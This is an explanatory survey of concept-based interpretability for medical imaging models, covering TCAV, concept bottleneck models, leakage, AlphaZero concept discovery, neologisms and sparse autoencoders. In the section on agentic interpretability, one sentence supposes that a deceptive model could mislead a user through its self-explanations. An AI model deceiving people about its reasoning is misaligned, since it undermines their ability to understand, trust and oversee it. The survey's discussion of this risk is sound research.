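In TCAV, a concept is whatever its example images have in common and the comparison images lack. If every example of a chest drain came from one portable X-ray machine, the vector might partly represent the machine.

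The random photographs also affect the result. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that the same analysis may give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples. In most of their experiments, however, the variance of the score hardly fell as they added examples. Some images have a sensitivity so close to 0 that a tiny change in the vector flips its sign, and each flip changes the count used for the score. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several runs that each use a modest number of random examples.

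Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, would rather change the count. They replace each image's yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

vote = Φ(S(x) ÷ τ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and τ is the uncertainty in S that comes from the choice of examples. If τ is 0.2 and an image's sensitivity varies between 0.01 and −0.01, its vote moves between 0.52 and 0.48, whereas in the original method it jumps between 1 and 0. In a class of four images, this change would shift the original score by 0.25 and the new score by 0.01.

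When votes are gradual, Schnoor and colleagues advise computing a single vector from all the examples instead of splitting them among several runs. Under their statistical model, one setting of the method gives the same average as the split runs with about a third less variance. The setting in the formula above is easier to interpret, since each vote is the probability that the concept's effect on that image is positive. But a doctor still can't learn from it how much the concept matters, because even a tiny effect gets a vote near 1 if there are enough examples to measure it precisely.

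Other researchers skip the classifier and subtract the average activations of the comparison images from those of the concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau found that this gave the most stable vectors from run to run for a given amount of computing. *ConEx* (2026), which combines concept vectors with saliency maps, uses this method on the grounds that it is more robust to perturbation than a trained classifier. A stable vector can still represent something other than the intended concept.

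Averaging cannot correct a poor choice of concept images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested several concept-based methods and found that different example datasets led to very different explanations. Many concepts were also harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. People in their studies found explanations with more than 32 concepts much less useful.

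A vector named after a medical concept can represent that concept poorly. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a melanoma classifier and built vectors for clinical concepts such as "irregular streaks", using 70 expert-labelled images for each. When they used random images as the comparison, the linear classifiers behind the vectors were only 50% to 65% accurate, where 50% is chance. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when they instead used images in which experts had marked the feature as absent.

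The new vectors had a different fault, in that those for opposite concepts were often the most alike. For example, the vector for regular blood-vessel structures was more similar to the one for irregular structures than to any other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both had the same comparison images. If so, each vector may mostly have represented the presence of visible vessel structures, whether regular or not.

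Yet irregular features had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed from layer to layer. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful scores. A dermatologist who saw only the scores would probably have approved of the model, even though such a plausible explanation may not be faithful to it. The network encoded some possible distractions, such as dark corners and rulers, more clearly than the medical concepts, with accuracies of 80% to 90%. Even so, according to the scores, a ruler made a malignant result more likely at one layer and less likely at another.

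Disagreement between layers is fairly common. For a standard image classifier, Nicolson and colleagues found that the layers were evenly split on the direction of a concept's effect in 2.1% of cases and disagreed considerably in 14%. They recommend testing several layers, checking whether a vector depends on where in the image the concept appears, and checking that the vectors of related concepts are related as an expert would expect. A doctor can judge the relations between concepts without knowing how the network works; a dermatologist, for example, can see that the vectors for "regular" and "irregular" should not be close together.

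### Concepts that occur together

Chest drains and collapsed lungs occur together, so a vector built from images of drains may also capture signs of the collapse. A classifier that uses only the lung edge could then get a high TCAV score for "drain", and the hospital might reject a sound model in the mistaken belief that it relies on drains.

Nicolson and colleagues produced this kind of error with artificial images. In one dataset, only triangles could be red. Colour was irrelevant to the class they tested, "striped triangle". "Red" still had a high score for that class, though the model recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set and probably did not use colour to do so.

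One response is to push the vectors apart. In a collection of celebrity photographs, "beard" and "necktie" have similar vectors because both are common in pictures of men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that grows as the vectors depart from right angles to one another. Training with this penalty made the vectors almost perpendicular, and they could still be used to distinguish images with a concept from images without it nearly as well as before. Too strong a penalty, however, would produce perpendicular vectors that no longer represent anything. Some concepts also belong together, so an expert would have to decide which pairs to separate. The vectors for a disease and its main symptom, for example, should perhaps not be perpendicular.

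*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) scores concepts together rather than one at a time. Its method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for all the other concepts and the outcome the model predicts. Where two concepts overlap, ICON attributes the shared part to the stronger one.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on a skin-cancer classifier by adding an artificial microscope lens to some of the images they used to examine the classifier. The lens was not in the training images, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. As they put the lens into more of the melanoma images, its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. Across this range, ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the scores based on concept vectors stayed high.

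They also examined a model that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, where chance was 50%. ICON indicated that the model relied mainly on the person's sex. When the team retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The retinopathy case lacked this kind of confirmation.

ICON also reports the share of the variation in a model's output that the listed concepts do not explain. In a model that estimates age from brain scans, 30 concepts and the person's real age left about 22% of the variation unexplained. This share indicates that an expert's list may be incomplete, which TCAV does not do, but ICON does not identify what is missing.

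ICON requires more from the expert than TCAV does, because it needs a few hundred images labeled for every concept instead of a folder of examples for each one. Its convention of crediting shared variation to the stronger concept reduces false alarms, but could hide a weaker concept that the model uses. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with separate tests.

### Concepts that do not follow a straight line

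Using a concept vector means assuming that more of a concept always corresponds to moving further in the same direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a linear classifier may separate a concept's examples even when the network has no single consistent direction for that concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers networks in which the values of a concept lie on a curved surface.

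Some measurements support the idea that models represent some concepts along a curve. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines attributes that range from one extreme to another in image-generating models. For every attribute it covers, the intermediate values lie far from the straight line between the extremes. Disease severity also ranges between extremes, so if a diagnostic network represented it the same way, a vector built from healthy and severe cases could misdescribe mild ones, where doctors may most need help. This is still a conjecture, because the measurements come from image generators, not diagnostic classifiers.

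Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022 to represent a concept by a region with a curved boundary instead of a vector. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the computation needed for such regions grows with the square of the number of random examples, while the computation for a vector grows linearly. ICON also assumes straight lines. It counts the curved part of a concept as unexplained, and a user cannot tell that part from a concept missing from the list.

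### Scores that someone has manipulated

Someone who wants a particular score can also easily manipulate the example images. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2022, first released in 2021), Brown and Kvinge made small changes to the pixels of concept images so that their activations resembled those of unrelated images or of another concept. They did not change the classifier. After the changes, "scaly" seemed much less important for recognising snakes, and pictures of corgis seemed important for recognising honeycombs. Changes designed for one network also worked to some extent on others, so an attacker might not need access to the model being examined.

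The comparison images are another weak point. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a vector can depend strongly on this rather arbitrary set, and that a deliberately altered vector can push scores towards 0 or 1. The paper leaves a general study of robustness to future work. Gradual votes and ICON reduce accidental errors, but neither protects against tampering. A hospital that receives a TCAV analysis from the company selling the model would therefore need to know who chose both sets of images. Ideally, its own doctors would repeat the analysis with images they collected themselves.

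## Models that predict through the expert's concepts

TCAV analyzes a finished model but gives a doctor no way to correct it. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of concepts that experts have named, then computes its output from those estimates alone. An expert can read the list, correct an entry and see how the output changes. Early versions were less accurate than neural networks trained in the usual way, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that a modern version was about as accurate.

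### From an X-ray to concepts to a grade

Their main example is the X-ray of a knee with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears away the joint. Radiologists grade its severity from signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. The model has two parts:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the X-ray, g is a neural network that estimates a value for each concept, and f turns these estimates, ĉ, into a predicted grade, ŷ. Since f never receives the pixels, the X-ray can affect the grade only through the concept values. Developers can build such a model from an ordinary network by giving one of its layers one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for any difference between a unit's value and the one a radiologist recorded.

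Take an invented case with two concepts, where f is the formula

severity = 0.5 + 1.0 × narrowing + 0.8 × spur

If g estimates narrowing at 2.0 and the spur at 1.5, the output is 0.5 + 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.7. When a radiologist notices that the supposed spur is an artefact in the image and sets its value to 0, the output falls to 2.5. This also gives her a counterfactual explanation, which is that the model would have predicted 2.5 without the spur. The explanation is certain to be accurate about f because f computed the new output. But as with the kidney marker in the Zurich system, she can't learn the effect of treatment from it.

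As in the wrist-fracture detector, only the middle step is readable, because g is an ordinary neural network. In the knee model, f was a small neural network too, so people could test it by changing the concepts but could not read it like the formula above. When the team replaced f with a weighted sum, the predictions were about as accurate but corrections helped less, and the team could not say why.

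Training a model on the concepts makes them easier to find. Koh and colleagues looked for the same concepts in an ordinary network after it had been trained, using linear models similar to the classifiers in TCAV. The linear models' typical error was 0.68 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

### Three ways to train the two parts

- In *independent* training, g learns to estimate the concepts from X-rays, while f learns to predict the grade from the values that radiologists recorded. The two parts work together only once training is over.
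- In *sequential* training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's estimates, including its mistakes.
- In *joint* training, both parts learn at the same time, and the computer minimises

grade error + λ × concept error

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to the concepts. At λ = 0, the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

The training method affects what happens when someone corrects a concept. Suppose g always outputs half the true size of a spur, so 1.5 becomes 0.75. In sequential training, f can compensate by learning a weight of 1.6 instead of 0.8, which gives the right contribution of 1.2. If a radiologist then corrects the value to 1.5, the contribution rises to 2.4 and the predicted grade is too high. After independent training, f has a weight of 0.8, so the contribution is too low before the correction, at 0.6,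 and correct afterward, at 1.2. Koh and colleagues found the same pattern in the knee models, where the independent model was slightly worse than the other two without corrections but the best of the three once all the concepts were correct.

### Simulated corrections to the knee model

The X-rays came from a long-running study of people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each of the 36,369 data points represents one knee at one visit, from a total of 4,172 patients. Radiologists had graded every knee, and the team condensed their grades to a scale from 0 to 3. The team also kept ten other signs that radiologists had recorded, which describe narrowing, bone spurs and hardened bone in different parts of the joint. It dropped eight more because they were absent from at least 95% of the training images and adding them made the predicted grades worse. These eight included cysts,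 so a radiologist who saw one would have no entry to correct.

The joint model had a root mean square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for the standard network. (This measure is a typical distance from the true grade that counts large misses more heavily.) The difference is small on a scale of 0 to 3, but using the concepts did not reduce accuracy. The joint model was less accurate in a second test on photographs of birds, where it named the wrong species in 19.9% of cases, against 17.5% for the standard network.

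Correcting just two concepts reduced the error on the knee X-rays from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. A program made the corrections, not a radiologist. It replaced g's estimates with the values stored in the dataset, always in the same order, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. The program didn't have to judge whether an estimate was wrong, and its corrections were always right by the dataset's standard. Koh and colleagues take the result as a hint that a radiologist and the model might do better together than either alone, but say that only careful studies with people could establish this.

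The dataset may also make the corrections look more helpful than they are. Radiologists had recorded most of the signs only for people who reached the usual threshold for osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit. Researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. A correction to zero could therefore give f information about the grade that nobody had read from the X-ray.

Corrections did not help every model. In one joint model, the team set λ to 0.01, so the concepts had almost no effect on training. Replacing that model's concept estimates with the true values slightly increased its error.

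### When a concept's value carries something else

Researchers call extra information in a concept's value leakage when the concept's name does not cover it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images. Its concepts describe features of the sample, such as the tumour's grade, which is how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope. But the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. In training, the model may learn to store clues about the spread in the value for tumour grade.

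Suppose two patients have equally aggressive tumours, but only the second patient's cancer has spread. The model reports "high grade" for both, with a value of 0.80 for the first and 0.99 for the second. A doctor sees the same finding for both patients, but f recommends different treatments because the values differ. If the doctor confirms the first patient's grade by setting the value to 1, f may switch to the treatment for a cancer that has spread, which is wrong for this patient even though the doctor's correction was accurate.

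Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much the model's value for a concept reveals about the outcome with how much the true value reveals:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] ÷ H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome y before anyone has seen a concept, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If the true tumour grade removes 20% of the uncertainty about the right treatment and the model's value removes 35%, the score is 0.15. A second score applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts, and would be high if the model's value for bone spurs revealed more about joint narrowing than real bone spurs do.

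Leakage can go undetected if accuracy is the only measure. In one comparison on artificial images, two models identified every concept and every class correctly. After a program set all the concepts to their true values, one model was as accurate as a model trained on those values, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. But on real images of skin lesions, the correlation between the first score and the accuracy lost after corrections was only 0.49, so the score is a rough guide there.

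Developers can prevent leakage by training the two parts independently and passing only "present" or "absent" from g to f, so that f cannot use the difference between 0.80 and 0.99. The model then cannot make up for a concept missing from the list, and it may be less accurate. Other developers let information from the image bypass the concepts. Koh and colleagues warn that a radiologist could then no longer change one concept cleanly, because the bypass might carry the same finding. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses among the sources of leakage.

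### Getting concept labels without paying experts for each one

Someone has to label every concept in every training image. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 123 papers on these models, 72 used the bird photographs and only six used the knee X-rays. Much of what researchers know about the method therefore comes from a task in which no expert has a decision to make.

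Labeling fewer images is one way to save money. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes cancer-imaging models trained on 10% of the concept labels, plus overall statistics about the concepts. Simulated corrections raised the AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules but only by 0.011 for breast masses.

Another source is the report that a radiologist has already written. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used phrase lists from a radiologist to find 11 concepts in the reports for 40,083 chest X-rays. The radiologist also drew up a table of which diseases produce which findings, and how strongly. The model treats each disease as a possible cause of a finding:

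P(finding) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Here b is the chance of the finding without any of the diseases, and each s is the strength of the link from one disease the patient has. With b = 0.05 and link strengths of 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.3 for heart failure, the chance of seeing opacities in a patient with both is 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 73%. The model then infers the most probable diseases from the findings.

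The average AUC was 0.80 with the radiologist's table, 0.76 when the model learned the links from the data alone, and 0.68 for a network that predicted disease directly from the image. The disease and concept labels came from the same reports, so these figures partly measure which phrases radiologists use together. One concept linked to pneumonia is "infection", which nearly restates the diagnosis.

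In the table, pneumothorax has a strong link to absent lung markings and a weak one to pleural disease. Chest drains are not on the list, so the second part of the model cannot take them as an input. However, the network in the first part could still learn to report "absent lung markings" because it has detected a drain.

When the list of concepts is much longer, a model can rely on findings that clinicians would not accept as evidence for a diagnosis. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, extracted 376,194 observations from reports and used them to examine how a model predicted 221 diagnoses from CT scans. The model's design is looser than a bottleneck, but it also ties predictions to named findings. One phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis,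 urinary tract infection and major depression. The phrase is probably a proxy for age. For 86 diagnoses, the team then restricted the model to findings that clinicians had specified as evidence. This did not lower the average AUC, which was 0.751 with the restriction and 0.741 without it.

Language models can also write the list of concepts, and models that match images with text can label them. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on drawings of two fictional types of robot, for which they knew the true rule. An ordinary network was correct 88% of the time. A bottleneck model with the right concepts was correct 84.5% of the time, and 92.0% after a program corrected every concept. When a language model chose the concepts, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 64.1% after the corrections, even though each correction was accurate.

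Leakage was the cause. When the team merely rounded the model's own estimates to yes or no, accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model had relied on small differences between the values. The team saw the same drop on two real datasets. Corrections do not always fail at this scale, though. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), mild corrections raised accuracy on the bird photographs from 76.5% to 83.2%. They fixed 61% of the errors but made 10% of the correct predictions wrong.

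The robot experiment also tested experts who make mistakes. When a simulated expert with about 80% accuracy checked at most one uncertain concept per robot, the accuracy of the model with the right concepts rose to 88.6%. When the same expert checked all of them, accuracy fell back to 86.0%. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time made the predictions slightly worse, because most of its errors were about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correction.

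When the list of concepts was incomplete, an expert could not make up for the missing ones by correcting those listed. Of the test robots, 40% had foot shapes that were missing from the training data. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model was right about 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the others.

Experts might also choose among several sets of concepts. Different sets may predict an outcome equally well, while only some of them make sense to a doctor. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) presents software that generates many candidate sets, discards the inaccurate ones and keeps a few that differ as much as possible. If the expert accepts one concept, the software can suggest others that work well with it.

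In a test on hospital records, the team defined a patient as needing urgent attention when at least two of five vital signs passed a danger threshold. The software recovered four of the five thresholds without any concept labels and missed the one for blood pressure. No expert took part, so it is unknown whether doctors would recognise a useful concept among the software's proposals or pick one that sounded familiar.

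### Correct diagnoses from wrong findings

A model can also reach the right diagnosis from concepts it has got wrong. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) shows a skin lesion that four methods correctly identified as melanoma, though three of them relied on at least one finding that was wrong for that image. Across five medical datasets, including the knee X-rays, 27.1% of the correct diagnoses from the strongest earlier method relied on at least one wrong concept. A hospital that checked only the diagnoses would have missed these errors.

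ReCAP, the team's own method, reduced the share to 9.6%. It requests one concept at a time, choosing the one that should best separate the diagnoses still in question. The concept detector can abstain when its confidence is low, and at the end the software removes any concept that does not affect the diagnosis. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85.8%, two percentage points higher than with the earlier method.

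Some of the improvement comes from listing fewer findings, an average of 2.0 instead of 4.7. In a simulation where the detector was equally unreliable on every concept, shorter lists accounted for the whole gain. On images of blood cells, ReCAP kept its advantage when all the methods used the same number of concepts, so there it also chose more reliable ones. A short list is quicker for a doctor to check, but it may leave out a finding that would have made her doubt the diagnosis. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues have not yet tested their explanations with clinicians.

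### What people did with the controls

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, December 2025) reports two studies in which people made the corrections themselves. In one, 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Players who saw the concepts chose the best move more often than players who saw only the recommended move. Of the 52 players who could also change the concepts with sliders, only 23 did so, and their moves were not significantly better. They agreed with the model more often, even when this did not improve accuracy.

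Bogani and Debole (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants in total. People could be more accurate with a concept bottleneck model than alone or with an opaque model, but only if they found the task difficult, could identify the concepts easily and actively used the model's controls.

The other study by Furby and colleagues involved 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each examined ten photographs and decided whether the patient had melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model estimated 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about 70% of these photographs. All participants could move a slider for each concept and watch the predicted diagnosis update, and one of the two groups also had saliency maps.

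Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders, making 93 changes on about a quarter of the cases. Furby and colleagues classed 48 of these as corrections, because the participant had moved a concept once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. They took the other 45 as attempts to see how the model responded. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the predicted diagnosis.

The concept values mostly became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not, unlike in the simulated corrections on the knee X-rays. Participants who used the sliders were right in 78.6% of cases and those who did not in 78.0%, a difference well within chance. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model gave weight to different concepts than the dermatologists did, though leakage could produce the same result.

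When participants did not use the sliders, their diagnosis matched the model's in 81.8% of cases, well above the model's accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues interpret this as too much trust. When participants used the sliders, only 65.6% of their diagnoses matched the model's original diagnosis, and the team concludes that the sliders helped participants judge how far to trust the model. But participants chose when to use the sliders, and may have done so mainly when they already disagreed with the model. The study also had no group of dermatologists who worked without the model or without the concepts, so it cannot show whether the model or the concepts improved the diagnoses.

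## When the model uses something the expert has no word for

A dermatologist with a slider for each of 22 concepts can see how the diagnosis depends on "scale" or "plaque", but she can't ask about a property missing from the list. TCAV has the same limit, because the doctor has to supply the example images. When explanations use only the experts' own vocabulary, experts can confirm or rule out only what they thought to ask about.

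In a talk summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Been Kim said that people and machines each have representations that the other lacks. Her example of one that people lack is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators found the move very strange, but it changed the course of the game.

An expert who investigates what a model relies on may find any of three things:

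- *A known concept.* The model uses something experts already have a name for, such as a bone spur.
- *An unnamed artefact.* The model uses an accident of how people collected the data, such as a bluish tint that nobody had thought to list.
- *A valid pattern that is new to the field.* The model uses something that really does bear on the answer, but experts have not noticed it.

An expert may be unable to tell at first whether a feature without a name is an artefact or a discovery, because in both cases it affects the output and the expert can't say why it should. Good accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't settle the question, since chest drains did help to predict a collapsed lung. The question is easier in chess, because a program that beats every human player probably has good reasons for its moves.

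### Finding concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) shows that researchers can read many human chess concepts from its network. Known concepts may not account for everything such a network does. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another strong chess model. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%.

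In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Like TCAV, their method represents a concept as a vector in the network's activations, but nobody has to supply examples of it.

The examples come from AlphaZero's own search. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The team recorded the activations at every step of the preferred continuation and of several inferior ones. They then searched for a vector whose product with the activations was higher at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the others. Suppose there are only three units, and the activations after one move are (5, 1, 2) in the preferred line and (3, 4, 2) in an inferior one. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives 5 for the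 preferred line and 3 for the other, so it passes at this step. Checking more steps and more inferior lines rules out vectors that passed by luck. Among those that remain, the computer picks one with as few non-zero entries as possible. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the product must instead be lower in the preferred line.

The team concentrated on ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. They took two versions of the program, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of chess strength, and kept positions in which the two disagreed about the best move. They also compared how many independent directions the activations spanned for AlphaZero's games and for grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations spanned 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something that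 the grandmasters' games lacked.

Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether another program, the student, could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. The team trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. When they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, it improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

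The other filter measured novelty. The team tried to reconstruct each vector from the main directions in the activations for grandmasters' games, and then from those for AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error with human games − error with AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every number of directions they allowed. That removed a further 27.1%, which left fewer than 2% of the original vectors. A positive difference means the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. It doesn't prove that no grandmaster had thought of the idea, since people may know a plan but avoid it because it is too hard to carry out under time pressure.

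### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

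| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen later and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. The grandmaster called a similar idea in another puzzle useful but "not natural".

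These results are encouraging, but the study had no control group. Some grandmasters might have solved the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations, or after seeing its play in random positions instead. The researchers required the student program to pass that second comparison but did not run it with the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves, although the researchers think players this strong already do so. With four puzzles per concept, a slightly easier second set could also account for part of the gain. The team presents the study as a proof of concept.

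An answer counted as correct here if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is a reasonable standard when the program is much stronger than the player. A hospital has no comparable authority to consult on whether a model's unfamiliar pattern is right.

The grandmasters also learned without a definition, through an example-based explanation. Schut and colleagues roughly describe some of the concepts, such as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that these descriptions oversimplify. A doctor might learn an unfamiliar pattern from sample images in the same way, but would find it hard to discuss the pattern with a colleague or record it in a patient's notes.

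### Words that people and models could share

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for concepts that a model uses but experts have no word for. Chess players talk about "forks" and "pins" because describing the pattern each time would take too long. Similarly, a new word could convey a human concept to a model or a model's concept to a person.

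They also see new words as a guard against confirmation bias. Researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit represents what they mean by sentiment. With an unfamiliar label, people might remember to check where the unit differs from their own concept.

One objection is that ordinary language can describe anything at sufficient length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree, but reply that a long description is awkward to combine with other words, whereas "house" readily gives "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also reject the objection that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve, because they expect the gap to widen once models surpass people.

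Researchers can add a word to a language model by giving the word a new embedding, the list of numbers through which the model receives it. They train only those numbers, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one test, a model had to guess a secret number between 1 and 9. It kept guessing 5 or 7, and even after 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of success. A new word that stood for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

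That word teaches the model a human concept, but an expert facing an unnamed feature needs to learn a concept from the model. Only one of the paper's three experiments attempts this. The team trained a word on answers that the model had rated highly, so that the word meant "good" by the model's standards. When they asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, the model rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. People could then read the answers and work out what the model rates highly. But the difference is modest, and no one tested whether readers understood the word better afterwards.

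In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to define their new words in English. They checked the definitions by substituting them for the new words and measuring whether the models behaved the same way. Across seven simple concepts, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change in behaviour, and the models' longer definitions produced 83%. For a word that meant "use the word 'like' often", the definition produced only 32%.

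A model's own definition of a word can be accurate even when it makes no sense to people. For a word that produced single-sentence answers, one model gave "lack" as a synonym. When the team asked that model for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a different model also gave much shorter answers. A reader who judged the synonym by plausibility would have rejected it. In a hospital, the opposite error is more dangerous, because a doctor might accept a definition that sounds right but has little to do with the feature. Replacing the word with its definition can expose both errors, at least in models that take instructions in words.

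### Models that teach their users

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for agentic interpretability, in which a language model explains itself over several turns of conversation, tracks what the user knows or misunderstands, and offers help before the user asks. The user in turn comes to understand better how the model works.

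In one hypothetical example, a chess tutor based on AlphaZero detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It introduces a new concept, "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability, and answers the player's questions. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could not ask why their own move was worse, and Schut and colleagues suggest adding that kind of exchange.

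Such a tutor has to be cooperative. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues say methods that inspect a model's internals may suit high-stakes uses better, because a conversation can miss important behaviour and a deceptive model could mislead the user. A method is also hard to evaluate when the user's replies are part of it. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on the path the conversation takes, which makes it hard to reproduce, and that a fluent reason need not reflect the computation behind the output. Two doctors could therefore get different accounts of the same model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end for people to compare and criticise. The summaries would help the doctors see where their accounts differ, but they would still need another way to find out which account was faithful.

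### What pathologists made of 10,000 features

Researchers can also extract features from a model automatically and ask experts to identify them afterwards. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (2026), did this with a model that turns small images of tissue into lists of numbers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary:

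x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the model's list of numbers for an image, each d is a component the autoencoder learned, and each a is that component's strength in the image. At most 30 strengths can be above zero for an image, which encourages each component to stand for something specific. The team trained the autoencoder on more than 120 million image patches from 32 types of cancer and obtained about 10,000 components, none of which had a name.

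Pathologists checked features by looking at the real patches in which each was strongest, and at artificial images in which software gradually increased that one feature and held the others fixed. As the software increased one feature, for example, more and more lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, appeared in the tissue. The artificial images help because a real patch contains many things at once, and a pathologist who saw only real patches might name the wrong one.

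The results include all three kinds of finding. One feature represented lymphocytes, a known concept. Another represented folds in the tissue, an artefact of preparing the slide, and researchers can switch it off so that a diagnostic model relies on it less. The team also reports that hobnail cells, which bulge from a surface like the heads of nails, are a previously unrecognised sign of mutations in EGFR, a gene that matters in treating lung cancer. Pathologists already had a word for these cells but had not connected them with the mutation, so a discovery can involve something experts can name but had not thought to ask about.

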